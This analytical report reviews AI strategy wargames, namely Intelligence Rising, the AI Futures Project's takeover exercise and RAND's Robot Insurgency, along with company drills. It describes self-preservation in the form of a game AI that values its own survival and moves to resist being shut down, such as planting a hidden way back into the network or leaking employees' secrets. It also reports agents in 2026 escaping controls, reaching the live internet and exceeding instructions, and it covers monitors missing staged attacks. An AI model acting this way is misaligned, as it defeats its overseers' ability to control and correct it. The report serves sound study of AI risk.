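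The study also did not separate experts' answers from those of other players, leaving that for later work. Its states were perfectly matched, which is rare among real rivals, and had invented names so that officials could speak freely. Even so, 59 per cent of players said in the survey that they had thought of a real country, and they named countries as different as Venezuela and North Korea.

The repeated runs give a sense of how far a single result can be trusted. Nine per cent of the teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, so a sponsor who ran that scenario once would probably have seen no nuclear attack and might have concluded that the crisis was manageable.

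## Games of an AI race and takeover: Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise

Schneider's nuclear wargame put 115 teams through the same crisis and counted what they ordered. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, has also been run dozens of times, but each run took its own course, and most of the evidence comes from the memories of the people who ran it. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI, runs an exercise in which one player acts as an AI system that may be trying to take over. Older games had trouble casting a convincing Soviet leader, and this exercise has the added difficulty that the player must convincingly portray a mind cleverer than anybody in the room.

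### From role-play to rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a role-play about AI strategy, which had no fixed rules for the next two years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a five-day workshop in 2019 produced a structured version, which the designers moved online when the pandemic began. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page lists five versions, including an educational board game.

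The game usually has four teams: the United States, China, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The designers tried other actors when the game was still free-form, but teams that neither built advanced AI nor governed it directly had little to do and hardly affected the outcome.

Each turn covers two years of game time. Each team assigns its researchers to projects and takes two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, though at least one must be public. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator, who does the work of a control team, then resolves everything at once. Teams back their actions with soft power, hard power, cyber power or money, all tracked as numbers. According to Intelligence Rising's player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice,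 and a five or a six counts as a success. Because each team has only two actions, an American team that tries to win the next election can do less about AI that turn.

Research follows stricter rules, set out in a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which others. The tree has one lane for language and another for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. At the fourth and last level, a team can build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single goal-driven system, or many separate AI services that together do as much.

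A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by getting one of its four resources three points ahead of the next-highest team and holding that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if anyone deploys a transformative system without enough safety work, or if global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, reaches zero. A game lasts four to six turns, which represent eight to twelve years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* gives a playing time of four to five hours, or about three for a shortened version.

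The structured game still depends heavily on the judgment of the facilitator, who decides whether a government can take over a company and how safe an advanced system is, and narrates what follows. Different facilitators made these decisions somewhat differently.

### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the study's authors, who had helped design the game, facilitated all 43.

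Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form recounting the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each then listed the lessons independently, and Saeri led a session to group them. Listing the lessons separately kept the three facilitators from influencing one another's recollections at this last stage, though they had been exchanging lessons for years.

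Racing was the most consistent pattern. When research was public, the technology companies almost always competed to advance as fast as possible, and in most games states joined in by backing their own companies. Company players spent much time telling governments that safety mattered, but then put most of their researchers on new capabilities and turned to safety when transformative AI was close. Almost every game had a safety advocate, and in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay, but no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern.

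Rival states often began negotiating only near the end of a game and usually ran out of time. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with serious research capacity defected. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader by hacking or by force to prevent deployment. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised teams that had played well for hours without securing their systems. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force, which slowed the American companies but generally did not decide the game.

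Games went better when states recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to verify compliance. They also went better when players paused development before anyone reached transformative AI, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. No player who finished a transformative system then held it back.

That finding deserves more weight than most because it went against many players' own views. All five conference games were held at events of the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk, and players elsewhere often had similar interests. Someone who worries about unsafe AI and still deploys it in a game has probably felt some real pressure to compete. But the decision also came at the end of an afternoon, when deployment was a way to win and the players, unlike a real company, would not have to live with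 the consequences. Jones had warned about this problem in games with a single move.

The study describes frequencies with words such as "most", "often" and "a handful", and gives no count of good and bad endings. A count would be hard to interpret because in virtually all games humanity's fate finally depended on a dice roll, and the facilitators usually rolled even after a solid agreement to develop transformative AI slowly and safely.

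### Patterns that came from the rules

Several of the recurring patterns follow closely from the way the designers built the game.

| What recurred | Rule or ruling behind it |
|---|---|
| Companies raced to build transformative AI | Building it safely was a way to win |
| Teams hoarded talent and power | A three-point lead in any resource was also a way to win |
| Governments reacted late to problems | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first |
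| China nationalised its companies more easily than the United States | American attempts had to pass extra checks, which stood for Congress or the courts |
| Deployment by several teams ended badly | Each team rolled separately for safety, and one failure spoiled the ending |

The last row comes from multiplying probabilities. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and failures are independent, three deployments all end well only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is a good argument against letting several companies deploy at once. If all three relied on the same safety research, their systems might tend to succeed or fail together, and the extra danger would be smaller.

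These rules may still be right. Nationalising a large company probably would be harder in Washington than in Beijing, and the designers had reasons for thinking that governments would lag behind. But because these beliefs are built into the rules, the games can only illustrate them and can't confirm them.

The finding that government players lacked policy ideas has a similar problem. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" reflecting new research on governing AI, but the study excluded every game that used it, so the poor policies came only from teams without this help. Comparing the two sets of games would show whether government players lacked ideas or the will to use them.

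Intelligence Rising was most accurate about the speed of AI progress. In 2019 its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might surprise them. By 2024, real progress had followed the game's timetable more closely than the designers' own estimates. The game was less accurate about who would lead. It gave the main roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as outside shocks, but smaller companies turned out to be producing much of the best AI.

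The role-playing is least reliable for China. Players generally portrayed its government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. After years of watching this, the facilitators wrote that they had grown more accepting of China "winning" a race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. But most players were American or European, and of the 35 in-person games, 21 took place in Britain and one in Asia. If the games changed the facilitators' view of China, they did so partly through Westerners' ideas of how its government would behave. The facilitators doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate, and they noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

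### An afternoon that starts in April 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives by the end of 2027. They chose that year because it seemed the single most likely one, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

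The project's exercise starts in April 2027, partway through the story. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs its own copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise starts there because it is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, before governments start considering extreme moves. The exercise takes eight to fourteen players about four hours. The project has run it more than thirty times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

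In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described a game in which he played the AI. He played with about a dozen people, including two in the roles of the president and his chief of staff, and one who played the whole of "the AI safety ecosystem". Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and the AI became more capable in every round, at the pace set in *AI 2027*.

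Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Another player reported that the possible goals include aligned ones, misaligned ones that conflict with what people intended, and mixtures.

A facilitator from the project guides play, but little is public about how the facilitator decides whether a move works. After *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* announced plans for an online version, a developer who wanted to help asked where to find the mechanics and noted how little the website offered. An adaptation by Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animal welfare, gave every player a set of printed "probability cards", presumably so that players could help set the odds. If the original works the same way, its outcomes depend on what the players collectively think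 an AI could do.

The project does not report how often the AI wins, but it says that most games end with somebody building superintelligence. In some games, inattentive governments cede power to the leading company. The AI may or may not follow human intentions. Cyberattacks always happen, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

Even a careful tally of wins would need to include the odds behind the dice. Suppose the dice produce a misaligned AI in 70 per cent of games, a misaligned AI wins half the time, and an aligned one never takes over. The AI then wins 35 per cent of games. If the organisers lowered the chance of misalignment to 30 per cent, the AI would win 15 per cent of games, even if the players behaved the same way. It is more useful to report how often a misaligned AI wins and what the humans did when it lost.

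The exercise's timetable is also an assumption, and Brewer's complaint about speeded-up clocks may apply to it. A fast timetable isn't necessarily a mistake, since Intelligence Rising's proved more accurate than its designers expected. But a game that fixes the speed of AI progress in advance provides no evidence about how quickly AI will progress, and in this exercise the speed also limits what governments can do.

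### When America led and when China led

One player took part in two variants of the exercise. In the first, the American president was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent power, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

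The player attributed the outcome to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If China refused its offer, the United States could carry on and probably win the race, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second variant, China put all its resources into catching up on computing power and was ahead on safety, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk.

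This argument may well be right, and anyone can examine it without trusting the game. The two endings add little support for it. Each variant was played only once, and if every game were a coin toss, a human win followed by an AI win would happen one time in four. The AI's goals also came from a random draw. In the second game, the draw produced an AI that sought power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they looked for flagrant misbehaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

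The project has since recommended a plan resembling the first variant. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. This is a recommendation, not a prediction. The games are only one of the plan's sources; the scenario's website (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*) also lists conversations with experts, discussions with policymakers and experience inside OpenAI. But the AI Futures Project sponsors, designs and runs the exercise and also writes the policy, so no independent body reviews the results before they are used, a role the Defense Science Board played after Millennium Challenge.

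### Nobody can play a superintelligence

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, gives a participant's account of how a game in Washington based on *AI 2027* ended. The room was full of well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The AI openly went rogue, which gave the humans the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They shut down every server in the world but still lost.

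The shutdown had taken a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Nobody played out what it did next, but at the end the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power, perhaps through hacking, manipulating people, or "something we'd never even think of".

The takeover in this game came from the players' beliefs about superintelligence, which they either brought with them or reached by talking. They may be right, since an AI much cleverer than any person might well recover from a few hidden computers. But the game did not test that step, so its ending isn't evidence for it. The game also produced the claim that an international shutdown would take months, which might be enough time for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. People who know data centres and emergency powers can check whether a shutdown would take that long.

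The problem comes up at every move, not only at the end. Suppose the AI player announces that it will take control of a country's power grid. If the facilitator asks how, the AI's success depends on a plan that a person made up in half an hour, so the game represents a clever human with unusual resources. If the facilitator instead assumes that a superintelligence would find a way, the move succeeds because of that assumption. The further a ruling departs from the player's plan, the more it depends on the facilitator's opinion.

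Dark Winter's ending also followed from its designers' assumptions, but critics could at least compare those with records of past smallpox outbreaks. American guesses about Hanoi in the SIGMA games could be checked within a year against what Hanoi did in 1965. There is no comparable record of how a superintelligence behaves. Green's role-players forecast human disputes fairly well, but they were people playing other people, so their success may not carry over to people playing an AI.

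The errors can also make the AI too weak. Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence would devise. A reader of *AI 2027* suggested moves its AI could have made before its makers shut it down, such as leaving a hidden way back into the company's network, letting a rival steal its weights, or leaking embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to restrain it. One co-author found these plausible but said that none had happened in the project's many wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. So if the AI loses a game, that doesn't show the human defence was sound.

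Some designers try to give the AI a real advantage. *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023) recommends an earlier role-playing game in which several players jointly act as one misaligned AI and the game master controls the humans trying to stop it. A commenter on another game proposed letting an online crowd play the AI while a handful of people play the governments. Both ideas give the AI more attention and working hours than its opponents, as a real system running many copies of itself would have. They reproduce the quantity of such a system's thinking better than its quality, because even a hundred people can't come up with a strategy that no person would think of.

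The other game was The Endgame, which the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley in early 2026 with about forty players. A game designer who took part describes it in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. Three people formed a team called "The AI", and some testers couldn't tell whether they represented a superintelligence or human criminals using hacked models. Teams could declare that they had released a new model or attacked another country, limited only by the game master's discretion. The designer wants a later version to have resources and rules, and an AI that gains powers in stages until it becomes "virtually unstoppable", because he thinks an even contest would be boring and unrealistic. Such a game would make its assumptions clearer, but the rules would guarantee that players lost once the AI reached the last stage, so the interesting result would be whether they stopped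 it earlier.

Language models could also play the AI or act as umpire. The AI Futures Project wants them to play the other characters in the online version of its exercise, so that people can play without a facilitator. Sentinel, a group that prepares for global emergencies, built a tool called grim, in which one set of model calls proposes possible outcomes of each move, assigns them odds and picks one at random, while another turns the result into a story. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* presents this as a way to run five to a hundred times more games. A model might also portray an AI system more accurately than a person would, and it could act much faster than the people opposing it, but it would still have to portray a successor more capable than itself.

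Matlin (2026) objects in *Position* that when a language model runs an open-ended wargame, its words determine both what an actor attempts and what becomes true in the simulated world. He lists "adjudication opacity" among the dangers and, for now, would use such games only to test the AI systems that take part. His objection also applies to a human facilitator, though players can at least ask a human in the debriefing why a hack succeeded. The model's practical advantage is that someone can give it the same move many times and see how much its rulings vary.

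### The organisers' case

Most of the organisers' claims do not depend on accurate rulings. The AI Futures Project says the exercise has helped its staff and many participants think about how AGI might arrive. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors classify Intelligence Rising as a teaching game, and report that it made large changes feel possible to people who had thought of them only abstractly. Players also learned that other teams could wreck their plans, and took cybersecurity more seriously afterwards. Kokotajlo recommended the earlier role-playing game as a way to examine AI safety from a hostile AI's point of view.

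The older games, especially Weinberger's part in Proud Prophet, give some support to the argument that officials learn from the experience of playing. An official who has tried to arrange a pause with China in the last half-hour of a game may better understand why that effort needs to start early.

Intuition learned from a game includes the game's assumptions. One player of the AI Futures exercise came away impressed by how early an AI could gain power through persuasion alone. Past a certain level of capability, everybody important had AI advisers, and the AIs used every human quarrel to their own advantage. The same player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. Someone who forgot that doubt would mistake a ruling in the game for a fact about AI. Levine's worry about vivid stories is stronger here, because players can compare a fictional Soviet move with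 the behavior of a real government, but there is no real superintelligence yet to compare with a fictional one.

There is little evidence so far that players learn anything lasting. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors offer only impressions from conversations during and just after games, and say that a separate study will use surveys and interviews. The AI Futures Project cites positive reviews. Adler writes in his title that the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk, but the change isn't necessarily an improvement. One commenter who had played both the AI Futures exercise and The Endgame thought they had taught about as much, although one took more than six hours and the other an hour and a half. That player wished the results had been faithful responses to creative strategies instead of quick calls by an overloaded game master.

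The organisers have a stronger case that games expose moves and weaknesses nobody had considered. In the Washington game, the players shut down every AI, including any that might have helped them find the rogue one. In the variant where China led, control of the company's computers became important during a power struggle, because whoever held them could write the standing instructions that the AIs obeyed. Missiles destroyed many data centres in the same game, which made Taiwan more important because each month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained. These observations don't need a superhuman player, because they follow from how people and machines depend on each other, and an analyst can check them after the game.

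### Games among people who agree

Organisers and players who share a view of AI may choose assumptions that lead to the ending they expect. They may also keep doubts to themselves during play, which would be groupthink in Janis's sense.

There is good evidence that Intelligence Rising's players and facilitators share a background. The game recruited players by word of mouth, and its facilitators say the resulting groups clustered around people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. The facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks. A fund associated with effective altruism initially paid for the study. The authors disclose all of this and call for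 other teams to build their own games and compare results.

The AI Futures Project has a wider range of players, including congressional staff and journalists. More than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*, and the exercise now begins in the world of that scenario. A later game that resembles the scenario is therefore only weak confirmation of it. The project did ask for disagreement. It offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and the people thanked for comments on *AI 2027* include Adler and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near. But reading a draft is different from playing the president, and a sceptic who joins the exercise still has to accept its opening and pace.

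The evidence for groupthink during play is much weaker. The players in the Washington game settled its most important question by agreement, and most of them apparently held the same view. We don't know whether anyone doubted it and kept quiet, but agreement among people who have thought about a problem for years is not in itself a sign of groupthink. Shared concern about safety did not stop any Intelligence Rising team from deploying. The players also often resisted the facilitators' view that one company could plausibly grow rich enough to control the future, so they were not simply acting out their organisers' beliefs.

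In September 2025, Sentient Futures ran its adapted exercise in Warsaw with 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played governments, AI companies, farming companies, funders and campaigners in a story that began in 2029. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that every run it held, including one of the original exercise, ended with the United States and China escalating towards war. Because these players came from a different movement, a consensus among AI safety researchers probably doesn't fully explain this result. However, all the runs shared a design in which great powers compete over AI, and the organisers say that the game was only as good as the players' ability to model their characters.

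Sentinel lists practical obstacles to varying the assumptions of an AI wargame with human players. The organisers had no experts to play the Chinese government, and changing the starting situation, the speed of AI progress or the odds of a misaligned AI took a lot of work. To test fairly whether shared beliefs determine the endings, organisers could run separate rooms of believers and sceptics with the same opening, facilitator and draw for the AI's goals. Kertzer's experiments suggest that mixing the two groups might not correct a bias, but separate rooms would at least show how far the ending depends on who is playing.

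## Rehearsing an AI incident: RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise and the companies' own drills

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. The players act as a committee of senior American officials. A briefer tells them what rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) have done, and they work out what to advise the president. Nobody plays the AI, so nobody has to act as a superintelligence, and the discussion stays on what a government could do, which some of the players know from experience. A year later, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits their makers had set, so the scenario can now be compared with real incidents.

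### From nuclear weapons to cyberattack

RAND first used the format, called "The Day After", for nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four sets of exercises for the US Air Force, with crises in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. More than 200 officials, officers, congressional staff, researchers and journalists took part. Groups of six to twelve acted as the president's advisers and wrote him a decision memo at each of three steps. On "the day of", the nuclear situation had just changed, for instance because a state was brandishing a new weapon. On "the day after", someone had used a nuclear weapon. The group then went back months or years to "the day before" and considered what the United States could do now to make the crisis less likely or less damaging.

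The researchers decided against adding a live opponent because each two-sided game might have gone its own way, making it hard to compare what different groups chose, and because running the games would have kept the staff too busy to watch. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would have looked more precise than the evidence was. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but claimed no statistical relevance for their findings. One option they listed was for Russia to keep all the Soviet weapons while the United States reassured nervous neighbours such as Ukraine. Something close to that happened in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons on its soil in return for security assurances, although diplomats were already working on it when the study came out.

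In 1995 RAND applied the format to cyberattack for the Defense Department. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs in five months of a crisis with Iran in which networks inside the United States were also a target. The players thought the government might not know that an attack was under way or who was behind it, and they wanted one office close to the president to take charge. They broadly agreed that shutting down a whole infrastructure would be a poor defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. They almost always thought the threat was more serious at the end of the exercise than at the start. They may have learned something, or the story may have made a possibility feel probable, as Levine had feared, and the format provides no way to tell these effects apart.

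### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version of the exercise. The players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials agree on advice for the president. Ten to sixteen people take part for two hours, with no preparation. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group, and the players discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up.

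In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, services are disrupted across the United States, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who did it. The players must decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that might be responsible.

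In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to act for themselves, for example by taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players review their earlier recommendations and say what they would do now.

RAND sets these scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics and technology have otherwise barely changed. It set this one sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

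| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former holders of top government posts | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the same run. Smith and colleagues pool the results, and they often report how many of the four runs a point came up in but not which ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether the officials in the fourth run wanted different things from the junior analysts in the third. That could matter a good deal, since Pauly found that officials were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than students were.

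### Three suspects and three policies towards China

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move fast to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, Washington would want a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, Washington would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

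That argument would also hold outside the game. But attribution mattered in large part because the designers hid the culprit in the first turn and offered military options against states.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This is probably the most useful part of the report for planners, because a real government might have to act for weeks without knowing who had attacked it.

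The exercise can't show what happens to a government that guesses wrong. If a group decides in the first turn that China is guilty and recommends mobilising, it still gets the same second-turn briefing as every other group, in which China has not reacted. In a game with a control team, the team would have had to decide what Beijing did during that week, and the players might have found that the help they now needed was no longer available. The second turn also gives the players a firm attribution, just after they have said that the United States needs better ways to make one.

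### A long list of missing things

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or what a shutdown would do to the people who depended on them. Many of the machines would be imports, so officials would have to work with foreign as well as domestic companies. Some players thought each machine would need a physical off switch in case the attacker had already taken over its software.

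They also wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, tell an accident from an attack, and restore finance, food supplies and health care from backups. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector, so the government might have to depend on AI companies for the analysis. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the government needed to organise a response. Ideas for striking back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

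The missing plans were for bringing in other countries quickly, shutting down infrastructure without a catastrophe for the public, continuing to develop AI for cyberdefence during an attack, and setting rules for fighting an opponent that exists mainly as software. Two groups also wanted a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what it should say. Some players thought citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

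Some of these gaps are probably real, but Smith and colleagues don't say which laws would have to change or which agency would own each new capability, and the players could hardly have worked that out in two hours. HHS staff who ran Crimson Contagion, by contrast, could name the doubtful statute and the missing sum of money. Smith and colleagues' list is a set of research questions. Many players also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent, but that conclusion is weaker than the list because it results from the designers' decision to have the agents already widely spread.

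Some of the items on the list also came up in 1995, when players wanted quick attribution, somebody in charge and a core of systems that would survive an attack. Either the gaps have lasted for three decades, or people who have just heard about a cyberattack of unknown origin tend to ask for the same things. The main difference is that the 2025 players were much keener to switch systems off, presumably because the attacker was running on them.

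### What fits into two hours

With about a dozen players and two hours, some of which goes to briefings, each person has less than ten minutes to speak. In what RAND calls light role-play, players represent the interests of their post but needn't stick to them or imitate anyone who has held it. No player represents Beijing or the companies whose machines the committee wants to turn off. Green and Armstrong thought role-players forecast well because each side had to react to the other's moves, but this exercise has only one side.

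Two features of the 1990s version are also less prominent. Smith and colleagues mention no decision memo, so the record depends on what notetakers wrote down and what RAND's analysts later judged important. The step back to "the day before" is now optional, and apparently only two of the four groups took it. Those two groups worried about the effects on security and civil rights if many networked products had shutdown switches.

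RAND has good reason to keep the exercise to two hours, because senior people can probably spare that much time and RAND can run the same crisis with many groups, which hardly any Cold War sponsor did. RAND also plans to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. That would be a better test than asking people which capabilities they want.

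RAND started the exercise without a government commission and paid for it from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. By contrast, the Air Force and the Defense Department had asked for the studies of the 1990s, so officials there were expecting the results.

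### Other rehearsals by researchers and governments

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in the series. Rich Girven of RAND said that by about October 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and that the aim was preparedness, not prediction. A later count on the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is in the hundreds.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. In the second, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action. Players who worried more about the danger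 to humanity leaned towards an understanding with China. They had all heard the same briefing, so the difference probably came from beliefs they already held.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural outbreak.

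Some of the measures that Two Moonshots players favoured for beating China to AGI would make it harder to get the Chinese help that every Robot Insurgency group wanted. RAND intends to look for patterns across its scenarios, and this conflict would be a good place to start.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025. It began with unclear intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then indications that China might have discovered AGI. Some players played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write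 one that covered them all. His doubt is a useful response to RAND's players, who mostly asked for plans.

*AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian policy institute, ran in the spring of 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The organisers urged governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately, though they called their findings preliminary.

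The follow-up these organisers describe is mostly more research and scenario work. None reports that a government has changed a plan.

### The companies rehearse a backlash

AI companies run exercises too, and the best-known ones are about politics. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. (Nothing in the article connects these sessions with RAND's method, despite the name.)

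The planners think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, much like the first turn of RAND's exercise. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle, because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy now depends heavily on AI investment, and anyone can already download models capable of harm. Curi writes that the effort is mainly to educate members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time but wanted to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

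OpenAI replied that it "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. It did not say whether a public revolt is one of them. Anthropic declined to comment.

Almost everything else about the companies' drills is private, including who takes part, how often they are held, whether anyone plays a hostile senator or a frightened customer, and what the companies decided afterwards. Some of the sessions may not have players, since people also say "gaming out" a problem when they mean holding a meeting about it. Historians could judge SIGMA because the Pentagon kept reports and eventually released them. If the companies write after-action reports, outsiders have not seen them.

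Fear of a backlash predates the summer's incidents. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported in March that several AI chief executives were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI in the run-up to 2028.

Companies also test some of their defences against a live opponent, which is closer to a Red team than the tabletop exercises are. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In a separate test, described in a report on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, the monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 staged attacks. They caught 8 every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. A company can try to improve on numbers like these, which is harder to do with a list of concerns.

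### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by 18 August, OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot on the live internet, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Monitoring raised an alarm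 within 15 minutes, and staff received the alert three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed more incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case they found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents don't appear to have revealed anything confidential, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

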